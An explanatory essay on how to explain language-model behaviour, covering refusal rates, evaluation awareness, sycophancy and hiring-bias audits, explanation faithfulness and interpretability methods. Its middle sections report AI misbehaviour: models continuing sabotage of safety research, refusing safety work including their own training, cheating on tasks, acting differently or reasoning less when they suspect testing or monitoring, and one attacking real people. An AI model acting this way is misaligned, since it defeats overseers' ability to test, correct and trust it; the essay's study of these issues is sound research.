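Many dispositions have a causal basis, such as the microscopic structure that makes a glass break when struck. A definition by Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also covers dispositions involving chance, where the basis and the triggering event together are causally sufficient for a certain chance of the response. A language model fits this definition well, because its weights and the prompt together determine the chance of each possible answer. Caution therefore requires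 nothing in the model beyond its weights. The philosopher David Armstrong treated "the glass is fragile" as shorthand for the inference that the glass would break if struck. On this view, "the model is cautious" is shorthand for a prediction about its answers.

Bird and others defend the stronger view that the most fundamental physical properties are dispositions with no further basis. This view does not justify ending an explanation at "the model is cautious", because the weights are a further basis and researchers can study them.

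Dispositions can also explain things other than their own effects. In *The metaphysics of dispositions and causes*, Handfield mentions a historian who cites one state's belligerence to explain why its neighbour entered an unwise alliance. Similarly, a model's caution might explain why a clinic's staff stopped using it. This explanation isn't circular, because the staff's response isn't part of what "cautious" means.

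### Bringing many facts under one description

In the 1980s, Philip Kitcher defended general descriptions in a different way. He argued that explaining means unifying, and that the best explanations let people derive many facts from a few patterns of argument. Suppose a model adds warnings to medical answers, declines to estimate doses and tells users to show their contracts to a lawyer. "Cautious" covers all three habits and suggests a fourth, that the model will hesitate to recommend a particular share. If new prompts confirm this, the description does more than rename the first three habits. Inventing a separate property for each habit would unify nothing. Taylor quotes Nicolas Malebranche, who similarly mocked philosophers for giving fire as many faculties as it has effects.

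Kitcher also required the patterns to be restrictive. Anyone can derive any fact from the premises that God wants it to be so and that whatever God wants is so. This pattern fits every possible fact, so it explains none of them. "The model gives the answer it thinks best" has the same defect, since no answer could count against it. Pres and colleagues, discussing models that propose scientific rules, add that an explanation has to be simpler than the system it explains, or it merely restates that system's predictions.

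Critics can accept all this and still deny that a unifying description explains anything. A tide table condenses thousands of observations and predicts next year's high tides, but it does not show why the sea rises. Defenders have to concede that "cautious" gives no information about how the model produces a warning or which words in a prompt trigger one, while critics have to concede that the claim that the model is cautious could be false, supports predictions and helps to locate the cause. They mostly still disagree about whether this is enough to count as explaining. On Taylor's account, the answer depends partly on the context in which someone asks.

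### When a rate is enough

A well-tested property explanation establishes how often a property appears in outputs to prompts from a stated distribution. Suppose a teacher plans to give 200 mathematics questions to a model whose accuracy on questions of the same kind is about 70%. If the figure is exact and the questions are independent, the teacher can expect about 140 right answers, with a roughly 95% chance of getting between 127 and 153. The teacher can then decide whether someone should check the answers without knowing why the model makes mistakes.

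The teacher would need to know more about the causes to raise the accuracy or to predict it on a new kind of question. The rate also explains little about why the model got question 12 wrong, beyond showing that such errors are common.

Property explanations can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test. Kempf and colleagues knew that the altered Qwen model gave harmful financial advice, but their search found that its answers were also much shorter. An experimenter who edits prompts must first choose a behaviour to measure, and surveying outputs is one way to find one.

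### Comparing models that received different prompts

A single rate can mislead when it combines prompts of different kinds. In this invented log, two models answer questions from different groups of users:

| | Medical prompts refused | Coding prompts refused | All prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 270 of 900 (30%) | 2 of 100 (2%) | 272 of 1,000 (27.2%) |
| Model B | 40 of 100 (40%) | 45 of 900 (5%) | 85 of 1,000 (8.5%) |

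Model B refuses more often than model A in both topics, yet its overall refusal rate is less than a third of A's. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises because both models refuse medical prompts far more often than coding prompts, and A received nine times as many medical prompts as B. If w is the share of medical prompts, a model's overall rate is:

w × (medical refusal rate) + (1 − w) × (coding refusal rate)

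For A, w is 0.9, which gives 27% + 0.2% = 27.2%. For B, w is 0.1, which gives 4% + 4.5% = 8.5%.

If both models receive the same mixture, A's rate is 2 + 28w percent and B's is 5 + 35w percent. B's rate is then higher by 3 + 7w percentage points, which is between 3 and 10 points for any mixture. With equal numbers of medical and coding prompts, for example, A refuses 16% and B refuses 22.5%. (With samples this small, chance could just about account for the gap in either topic, so the calculation treats the rates as exact.)

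The original overall rates still correctly describe what happened, and they would help someone estimate how many complaints each group of users will make. But they are a bad guide to choosing a model. Suppose the company that runs A sees the two overall rates and switches to B to reduce refusals. If B's rate for each topic stays the same, refusals will rise from 27.2% to 36.5%. A change in the mix of prompts can also make a model seem to change over time. If 90% of the prompts A's users sent were about coding, its overall refusal rate would fall to 4.8% without any change to the model.

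Recalculating the rates for a common mixture of topics corrects for topic but not for differences within a topic. B's 100 medical prompts might include a larger share of questions about overdoses than A's 900, for instance, which could explain why B refused medical prompts more often. Giving both models the same prompts removes this problem too. *Explaining Behavioral Shifts in Large Language Models Requires a Comparative Approach* (Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues, 2026) lists a shared measurement setting, such as paired prompts, first among its requirements for explaining how versions of a model differ.

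The choice of prompts can still affect the result. In this log, B refuses more than A in both topics, so it ranks higher with any mixture of the two. If A refused more medical prompts and B more coding prompts, the ranking would depend on how many of each the researcher included.

### Behaviour that appears only under a rare condition

An average can also hide where a behaviour occurs. Suppose a judge finds an invented citation in 10% of a model's answers. The model might invent citations in a tenth of its answers to every prompt, or in all its answers to a tenth of the prompts, such as those that ask for court cases. The two cases look the same with one answer per prompt. With two, both answers contain an invented citation for about 1% of prompts in the first case and 10% in the second.

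In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a set of tasks that tempt a model to cheat. The model's average cheating rate was about 10%, but that figure describes few of the tasks well. The model cheated in almost no attempts at most of the tasks, and the average came mainly from two tasks on which it cheated often.

When the condition is rarer still, a test may miss the behaviour altogether. Suppose a model leaks private data if and only if a prompt has a feature found in one prompt in 1,000. A test of 1,000 random prompts has a 37% chance of including none with that feature. If no answer leaks data, the test rules out only leak rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. For a service that answers a million prompts a day, that rate would mean 3,000 daily leaks. In a real example of an average hiding a flaw, Kempf and colleagues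 could not detect on WildChat prompts that the altered Gemma model assumes its user is a woman.

Researchers who suspect a particular condition can test it separately. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether several of Anthropic's models would sabotage safety research. None of them began any sabotage unprompted. When the researchers placed the models in situations where sabotage was already under way, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 did so 4% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did. The unprompted test alone would have made the four models look equally safe. However, someone has to think of a condition before testing it, and a search through ordinary outputs can suggest the condition only if the behaviour appears there at least once.

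### One property with several causes

Outputs that share a property may have little else in common. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, mainly to see whether the models would sabotage safety research. The study found frequent refusals to help with the research. In some, the model objected to the direction of the research, and in others to taking part in its own training or to the scope of the work. A single refusal rate counts all these together, and a description such as "reluctant to help with safety research" makes them sound like one trait.

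The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the behaviour. Suppose a laboratory's model refuses 12% of requests. That rate is equally consistent with each of the three objections causing a third of the refusals and with a general dislike of safety research causing all of them. In the first case, telling the model that it is training some other model might remove the refusals about its own training, but the other two objections would keep the rate at 8%. In the second case, the same edit would probably have little effect.

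The reasons a model gives for refusing may also differ from the actual causes, so researchers would have to test each reason with a minimal pair. For example, they could give the model the same task twice, changing only whether the model being trained is itself or another model. If specifying another model removes the refusals that cite self-training and leaves the others unchanged, the refusals probably have separate causes.

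In later tests, AISI found that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused to help with safety research. They refused far less often than some earlier models did, but the refusal rates don't show whether Anthropic removed one shared cause or several separate ones, or which change in training was responsible.

The argument from unification is weaker when the answers it unifies have different causes. A model may give medical warnings because of its safety training, and legal warnings because it was trained on lawyers' websites that contain them. "Cautious" may describe both, but predictions based on that description will hold only while both causes continue to operate. If the developer changes the safety training, the medical warnings may disappear while the legal ones remain.

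### When the test differs from use

Developers usually measure a model's traits in tests, but they want to know how it will behave in use. If tests and use differ only in their mix of topics, the calculation for models A and B can correct for the difference. That correction is not enough if the model can detect a test and behaves differently when it does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary case of the same kind, which it credits to Sungho Choi. A triangle has an internal property that would turn it into a rectangle if anyone began to count its corners. Every count would give four, even though the figure has three corners when nobody is counting. Repeating the count would not reveal the error, because counting causes it.

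In one pre-release test described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it follows its intended goals. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it, and that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

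The 96% figure is itself a property of many outputs, and it does not show that suspicion changed what Mythos 5.2 did. It does show that the test contains little evidence about how the model behaves without that suspicion. Let a be the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test, r₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and r₂ its rate in the others. The test measures:

a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂

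Suppose a, the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, is 0.96. Suppose also that the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test but does so in 30% of other runs. The misbehaviour rate in testing will be 1.2%. If the model never suspects a test in ordinary use, its rate there will be 30%.

A larger test helps less than it seems to if the model often suspects that it is being tested. If a model behaves well in all of 500 test runs, the result rules out rates of bad behaviour above about 0.6% in similar tests, at 95% confidence. But if the model voiced suspicion in 96% of the runs (a = 0.96), only about 20 runs remain, and 20 good results rule out only rates above about 14%. The model may have suspected a test in some of those 20 runs too, since it can recognise a test without writing that it has.

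None of this matters if r₁ and r₂ are equal. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this consistency "evaluation invariance" and distinguishes it from evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found evidence inside the network that the model had recognised a test and let this affect a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

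In a counterfactual experiment, peralice took a task on which Claude models sometimes cheat and added a sentence at the start saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and chose this sentence because it was the most revealing of several edits in an earlier study. The sentence might also remind the model to behave well, whether or not it tells the model anything new about being tested. Either way, a cheating rate measured with the sentence in place would be a poor estimate of Fable 5.2's rate without it.

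Suspicion of a test can also make behaviour worse. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

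Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. A model that mistakes a real situation for a simulated one could do real harm. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises is weaker evidence of a good disposition, because a deceptive model could also appear harmless in such a test (Apollo Research, 2026).

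## Properties that are defined by comparisons

To find out whether a model behaves the same way when it suspects a test, a researcher has to change the prompts and check whether the answers change too. Answers to one fixed set of prompts can't show this, however many there are. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, and bias for or against a group of people also require this kind of comparison. "Sycophantic" and "biased" describe a model in general, as "cautious" does, but researchers measure both traits with minimal pairs, which are pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect.

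Suppose a student asks a model to check a proof and adds "I'm fairly sure it's right", and the model calls the proof correct in 90% of its answers. If the rate is also 90% for a student who writes "I'm fairly sure it's wrong", the model is lenient. If the rate for the second student is only 40%, it is sycophantic. The answers to the first student could be identical in both cases, so nobody could recognise the sycophancy by reading them alone.

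A comparative trait therefore combines the two forms of explanation. Each pair of prompts gives a counterfactual result about one prompt, and the trait is what the results from many pairs have in common. If g is a prompt edit and r(x) is the behaviour rate on prompt x, a model has the trait when r(g(x)) tends to be higher than r(x) over a reference distribution D.

### The invariance condition

Pres and colleagues define sycophancy as a failure of invariance. The condition is:

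f(g(x)) = f(x) for all x

Here f(x) is the model's answer to prompt x, and g changes the user's stated opinion but not the task. A pair of answers scores 0 if they mean the same thing and −1 otherwise. With a different g, the same condition applies to bias or sensitivity to paraphrase.

If a model samples its answers, the condition has to compare behaviour rates instead of single answers, so it becomes r(g(x)) = r(x). This condition differs from what people usually mean by sycophancy. A model that contradicts every user violates it, so a test for sycophancy also has to check that answers move towards the user's opinion. The condition allows a model to call every proof correct, even if half of those verdicts are wrong.

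An experiment can establish that an edit changes a model's answers, but calling the change "bias" or "sycophancy" also requires a judgement that the edited feature should not matter. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) describes 3,000 decision scenarios with swaps of supposedly irrelevant features. One swap changes James Smith to Jamal Washington, and another replaces an MIT credential with one from a state university. Few people would defend a hiring decision that depends on the name, but some employers would defend one that depends on the university. A user's opinion can likewise be good evidence if the user is an expert.

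### Average effect and spread

The usual summary of a comparative trait is the average effect, which is the mean, over prompts, of the behaviour rate after the edit minus the rate before it. For n prompts:

average effect = (1/n) Σ [r(g(xᵢ)) − r(xᵢ)]

Suppose that adding "I'm a nurse" to questions about medicines changes how often the answers state a dose. The rate rises by 40 percentage points on the half of the prompts that concern adults and falls by 40 points on the half that concern children. The user's profession makes a large difference on every prompt, but the average effect is zero, which might suggest that the model ignores it. The standard deviation of the effects, a measure of their spread, is 40 points.

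A company needs the average effect to predict how many more doses its chatbot will state if nurses identify themselves. It also needs the right mix of prompts, because the average depends on the mix and would be 24 points if 80% of the questions concerned adults. A researcher needs the spread to find out whether the model uses the profession at all, and a nurse needs it to find out whether mentioning the profession could change the answer to a particular question.

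A researcher can estimate the average effect from one answer to each version if there are many prompts. Estimating the spread usually requires repeated answers, because sampling error makes the measured effects differ even when the edit does nothing. With 30 answers per version and a true rate of 50%, the measured effects of an edit that does nothing would have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points.

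If a model gives a single yes-or-no decision on each version, a pair can flip in either direction or not at all. When b of n pairs flip one way and c flip the other, the average effect is (b − c)/n and the flip rate is (b + c)/n. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models to screen fictitious applicants for 6,006 real job postings, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for a distinctively Black or distinctively White name. GPT-3.5-turbo chose only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, so its average effect was 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names and its flip rate was 5.8%. Llama-3.1-8B had an average effect of 3.0 points in favour of Black names and a flip rate of 15.2%. The two average effects are similar in size, but decisions differed within a pair about 2.6 times as often for Llama.

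Some of these flips may not be due to race. Replacing one White name with another would probably flip some borderline decisions too, and an auditor would have to measure how many before attributing the rest to race. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) used a related baseline in *Bias in the Tails*. They had four models write nearly a million summaries of synthetic résumés under names associated with eight combinations of race and gender, and they ran every version twice. Average sentiment differed between the groups by at most about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. However, two summaries of the same résumé shared fewer words when the names differed than when the researchers repeated the run with the same name, so the names had some effect beyond random variation.

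A language model then made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries. Nghiem and colleagues describe the result as "symmetric instability", meaning that the assessment of the same résumé could change with the name, but no group consistently gained. An audit that reports only average effects could miss this instability.

Averages are also of little use to an applicant who wants to know whether bias affected their own case. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes an applicant whom a scoring system rejected with 28.1 points. After the auditors neutralised the features that stood in for sex, age and race, the score was 66.3, enough to advance. Finding half of all such harmed decisions required reviewing 1% of cases with their tool, but 32% when cases were selected by group membership. The advantage was smaller for finding 90% of the harmed decisions,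 which required reviewing 54% of cases with the tool and 64% without it.

### An audit of hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied how the average effect of a name depends on the rest of the prompt. They started with 120 real résumés from information technology and removed nine very long ones to save memory. They gave the model each résumé under names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White man or woman, such as "Tamika Williams (She/her)" and "Todd Baker (He/him)", and asked it to decide whether to interview the candidate.

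Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a brief legal reminder to a long statement of fairness principles. In the simple setting, the prompts resembled those of earlier studies, which had found that such instructions worked. In the realistic setting, the researchers added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between the paired groups.

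The table gives the gaps in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers are gaps in favour of Black or female candidates. The realistic setting here uses text from Meta.

| Model | Race gap, simple | Race gap, realistic | Gender gap, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 6.8 |
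| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

With the legal reminder and the Meta text, for example, Claude recommended interviews for 64.2% of the résumés under Black names and 52.9% under White names. The instruction also affected the race gap, which for Mistral in the realistic setting was 4.1 points with one instruction and 14.9 with another.

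The same edit to the name had different effects in the two settings, so the question "is Claude biased?" has no single answer. A tester who used only the simple prompts would have concluded that the instructions against bias worked.

Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's remarks about diversity had encouraged the models to favour Black and female candidates. They tested this explanation of a comparative trait with another counterfactual edit, removing those passages from the prompts for the three commercial models. The gaps stayed about the same size, which is evidence against the passages being the main cause but doesn't show which part of the added text was responsible.

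Another possible cause is that the company text made the models stricter, which exposed an existing preference. A name can change only a borderline decision, and the simple prompts left few of those. Mistral recommended interviews for 87% of candidates in the simple setting and 40% in the realistic one, and Gemma-3 12B's rate fell from 86% to 54%. The other two openly available models still recommended about 80% or more, and their race gaps were much smaller.

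Another experiment fits this account. The researchers asked commercial models to write a sentence or two of reasoning before deciding, which reduced the average race gaps with the Meta text to between 0 and 4 points. They then told the models to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%, and the gaps rose to between 5 and 8 points. A proper test of this account would have to vary only the strictness of the prompt.

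In one version of the test, Claude 4 Sonnet favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points, and its decision on 63 résumés changed with the name and pronouns. Its reasoning never mentioned race or gender in these cases. For one résumé, it decided that the government experience of "Tamika Williams" was transferable and recommended an interview. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly for lacking experience at modern technology companies. Each explanation sounds reasonable by itself, so a reader can notice the inconsistency only by comparing the two.

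A name conveys more than race, so something else about the names might have caused the effect. Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of simple examples to estimate how activations differed between Black and White candidates, and between men and women. They then adjusted the activations of the four openly available models to cancel those differences. The average gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. This suggests that the models were responding to race and gender, although the adjustment may have removed other information too.

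The audit covered one occupation, two racial groups and two genders, and most prompts lacked a detailed job description. Its models date from 2025 or earlier. Gao and colleagues found that the models in their study released in 2024 or later either favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points or showed no significant gap. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap for race or gender. But their prompts gave only basic details of the job. Karvonen and Marks found little bias with similarly simple prompts, so a null result may not hold in other settings.

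The format of a test can matter more than the feature under study. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports an audit that reused Morla and colleagues' profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage. In that audit, the largest effect came from a candidate's position in the list, not from the candidate's name.

### Testing a general claim with a pair

A minimal pair can also test a general claim about a model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. If the car continues ahead, it hits a barrier and kills the four men in the car. If it swerves, it kills four women crossing on a red signal. The two groups have the same occupations.

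GPT-5.2 chose to continue ahead. It explained that holding course is generally preferable to swerving into people, which the researchers summarise as a principle of "not taking active measures". The principle does not depend on gender, so it implies the same choice if the men and women change places. When the researchers swapped them, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and also reversed its choice.

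One such pair refutes a rule without exceptions. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that GPT-5.2 usually prefers inaction, and it doesn't establish that GPT-5.2 generally favours women. The researchers sampled only one output for each version, so the reversal could be due to chance if the model chooses almost at random when the numbers of deaths are equal. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 described its choice as arbitrary. Mayne and colleagues note that they would need repeated answers to check such a description.

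To evaluate explanations more generally, they measured counterfactual simulatability, the degree to which an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The procedure has four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a related question, such as one about a patient with a slightly different medical record.
3. Another model, the predictor, sees both questions and the first answer, and predicts the answer to the related question. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
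4. The first model answers the related question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

If A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without explanations and A₁ their accuracy with them, the Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is:

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.50% to 82.05%. This gain of 9.55 points is 34.7% of the possible 27.50. An NSG of 1 would mean that explanations made every prediction correct, an NSG of 0 would mean that they did not help, and a negative NSG would mean that they made predictions less accurate on average.

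Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets covering health, business and ethics, and averaged the results over five predictors. NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The explanations therefore contain useful information about how the models decide, but even the best model's explanations achieved only slightly more than a third of the possible improvement. For each of the ten models with published figures, between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

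These averages hide large differences between subjects. NSG was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B on those dilemmas it was −30.4%, which means that predictions of its choices were less accurate with its explanations than without them.

The result also depends on the predictor. When the related question did not change the first model's answer, predictors without an explanation wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of cases, compared with 12% to 20% for predictors with one. Part of the gain may therefore come from explanations making predictors less inclined to expect a change, regardless of what the explanations reveal about the model's criteria.

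### Changing one feature or several

Mayne and colleagues criticise earlier studies for changing only one concept at a time. Such edits cannot test whether an explanation captures how features combine, and they can produce impossible cases. For example, a patient who went through menopause at 40 or later becomes 30 to 39 years old, or an employee becomes an executive but keeps an entry-level salary. For six of the seven datasets, the researchers therefore chose pairs of existing records that differ in at most two features.

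These pairs are more realistic, but they are less useful for finding causes. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a White woman who had never married earned more than $50,000 a year, citing mainly her job as an executive. It made the opposite prediction for a Black, divorced woman whose record was otherwise the same. Its first explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, so it gave an observer no reason to expect the change. Because the two records differ in both race and marital status, the pair cannot show which one changed the prediction, or whether the change required both.

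The measured value of an explanation also depends on the kind of edit. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several ways of rewriting yes-or-no questions, such as replacing a key term, changing "all" to "some" or adding background facts. When a weaker judge predicted the answers, replacing a key term produced the largest gains in four of six settings. With a stronger judge, changing words such as "all" was among the most effective edits, and explanations raised accuracy by only about 15 points on average, half the gain for the weaker judge. The stronger judge could already predict many answers without an explanation. Reports of how informative an explanation is should therefore state which edits and which judge were used.

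### From a broad description to an edit

A general description of a model's behaviour can also suggest which edits to try. If users complain that a model is sycophantic, the obvious edit is to change the user's stated opinion. A description such as "refuses too often" leaves far more possible edits, and someone has to search through them.

Researchers at Google DeepMind built agents that carry out such a search while comparing two models. The agents write their own prompts, unlike the procedures that Kempf and colleagues tested, which used a fixed set. An agent has up to ten turns and can request up to five answers at a time from each model. Its instructions are to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and to report both a difference and the conditions under which it occurs.

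In one comparison, an agent reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro often adds a suicide helpline when it refuses to explain how to make a weapon, while Gemini 3 Pro offers such help only when the user mentions self-harm. The report on Gemini 3 Pro contains a counterfactual claim, which a researcher could test by adding a mention of self-harm to the same request.

To check the agents' accuracy, the researchers gave one of two otherwise identical models a hidden instruction that applied only under a certain condition. In one test, the model replied in French to prompts of fewer than 30 words. An agent reported that the model answered English prompts in French when they were shorter than about 175 characters and in English when they were longer than about 180. The agent received full marks, although the real rule was based on word count. Two prompts with the same number of words but different numbers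 of characters would be needed to distinguish the two rules.

The agents were generally better at finding the changed behaviour than the condition that triggered it. One agent noticed that a model indented its code by two spaces rather than four, but not that this happened only when the prompt mentioned an animal. The researchers caution that this difference may reflect their choice of behaviours and conditions. One would also expect it from the task itself, since any prompt that meets the condition can reveal the behaviour, but identifying the condition requires similar prompts that do not meet it.

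Access to a second model helped most clearly with subtle changes, such as answers about 10% longer than usual. An agent that could question only the altered model almost always did worse on these, because it had no record of the usual length. When the two models were identical, the agents rarely reported a difference.

Like Kempf and colleagues' procedures, the agents failed to detect that the altered Gemma model assumes its user is a woman. An agent with no hint about gender has little reason to ask a question that would reveal the assumption. Someone who already suspected it could ask the model twice what to wear to a wedding, once without mentioning gender and once as a man, and compare the answers.

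## The same distinction inside the network

To process a prompt, a language model computes numbers called activations at every layer and every position in the text. Researchers explain activations in the same two ways as they explain behaviour. A feature description, such as "names of cities", is a property explanation, because it describes a property shared by many inputs that activate one part of the network. Activation patching produces counterfactual explanations, because it compares two runs of the network that differ in one activation.

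### How a feature description is made

An activation is a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and a direction v is another list of the same length. To find how active the direction is at some point in a text, a program multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in v and adds the products. If h(x, t) is the activation at one layer when the model reaches position t of text x, the result is:

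a(x, t) = h(x, t) · v

The direction may correspond to a single neuron or to a feature from a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Jiang and colleagues used to compare models' answers. The usual way to describe it has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large collection of texts and gather the passages in which the direction is most active.
2. Show these passages to a language model, which proposes phrases that might describe them.
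3. For each phrase s, have another model, the simulator, predict how active the direction would be at each position if the phrase were correct.
4. Keep the phrase whose predictions correlate best with the actual values.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, write the score in the last step as an average over texts. If â(x, t, s) is the simulator's prediction, then:

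score(s) = mean over x of corrₜ[a(x, t), â(x, t, s)]

Here corrₜ is the correlation across the positions in one text. In this invented example, a simulator tests two phrases on one sentence:

| | We | flew | to | Tokyo | in | March |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted from "names of cities" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "travel" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

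The correlation is 0.97 for "names of cities" and 0.64 for "travel", so the first phrase is the better description. Real descriptions fit less well. Li and colleagues scored published descriptions of 1,550 features from Llama-3.1-8B and found an average correlation of 0.43.

A feature description, like any other property explanation, needs a reference distribution. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues picked a neuron in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, and read the sentences that activated it most. The sentences seemed to follow a consistent pattern, but sentences from a different dataset could suggest a different meaning for the same neuron. They attribute this partly to common text collections covering only narrow slices of possible English, and recommend using several datasets.

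### How activation patching works

In the Paris and Rome example of activation patching, x is "Paris is the capital of" and x′ is "Rome is the capital of". The experimenter replaces the activation at one layer and position in the run on x with the corresponding one from the run on x′. If M(x) is the model's output on x, and d measures the difference between two outputs, the effect of the replacement is:

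effect = d[M(x), M(x; h(x, t) ← h(x′, t))]

For d, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend a measure based on logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next word before it turns them into probabilities. Let L be the logit for "Italy" minus the logit for "France". The measure expresses the change in L as a share of the whole gap between the two unaltered runs:

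(L_patched − L_Paris) / (L_Rome − L_Paris)

Suppose L is −5 in the Paris run, 5 in the Rome run and 3 after the replacement. The share is 8/10, so this activation carries most of the information that makes the two answers differ. An experimenter who repeats the test at every layer and position can map where the network holds that information.

The second input determines what the experiment tests. Both prompts ask for a country, so whatever represents that request is much the same in the two runs, and copying it changes little, even if the model couldn't answer without it. To locate what represents the request, the experimenter would need a second input that keeps the city and changes the question, such as "Paris is the birthplace of". Lipton's condition on contrastive explanations applies here too, since a cause equally present in both cases cannot explain why they differ.

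Some researchers damage the input by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the key word, instead of using a second prompt. They then restore one activation at a time from the undamaged run to see which ones recover the answer. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with replacing the key word by a similar one, as when "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". They used 145 pairs of factual prompts and GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around the 16th layer, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign that the model retrieves facts there, but the peak largely disappeared when the word was replaced instead. In another task, different components appeared important depending on the method.

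Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network into states that never arise with ordinary text. They recommend replacement instead, although they do not call the results from noise illusory. Masking words in a prompt raises a similar problem, because a model may react to the broken text rather than to the missing word.

Even with a well-chosen pair of prompts, the activation from the Rome run may contain much more about Rome than its country, and the experimenter copies all of it at once. The result also applies only to these two prompts until someone repeats the experiment with others.

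### When a feature is active and what it does

A feature description covers only which inputs activate the feature. The feature's effect on the answer depends on how later layers use it, and the passages that activate the feature contain no direct evidence about that. Two features with the same correct description could therefore have opposite effects on the answer, or one of them could have no effect.

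Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons that OpenAI researchers had generated with GPT-4. They treated each description as both an observation and a causal claim. As an observation, it implies that the neuron is active on all texts that refer to some concept and on no others. As a causal claim, it implies that the model uses the neuron to process that concept, so changing the neuron should change the output accordingly. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates as observations, and the neurons showed little or none of the causal effect the descriptions implied. However, a neuron whose description is wrong would probably fail the causal test anyway, so this result does not show how often a correct description gives the wrong idea of a feature's effect.

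Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, scored descriptions of thousands of features in four models separately on inputs and outputs. To test a description against inputs, they had a language model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and checked which group activated it more. To test it against outputs, they held the feature's value artificially high while the model under study continued openings such as "I think". They did the same with two other features chosen at random. A judge then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

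For one set of features from Gemma-2 2B, descriptions based on the passages that most activate a feature passed the output test 49% of the time. Descriptions based on the words a feature makes more likely passed about 55% to 57% of the time. Descriptions based on passages usually did better on the input test, and combining both sources gave the best results overall.

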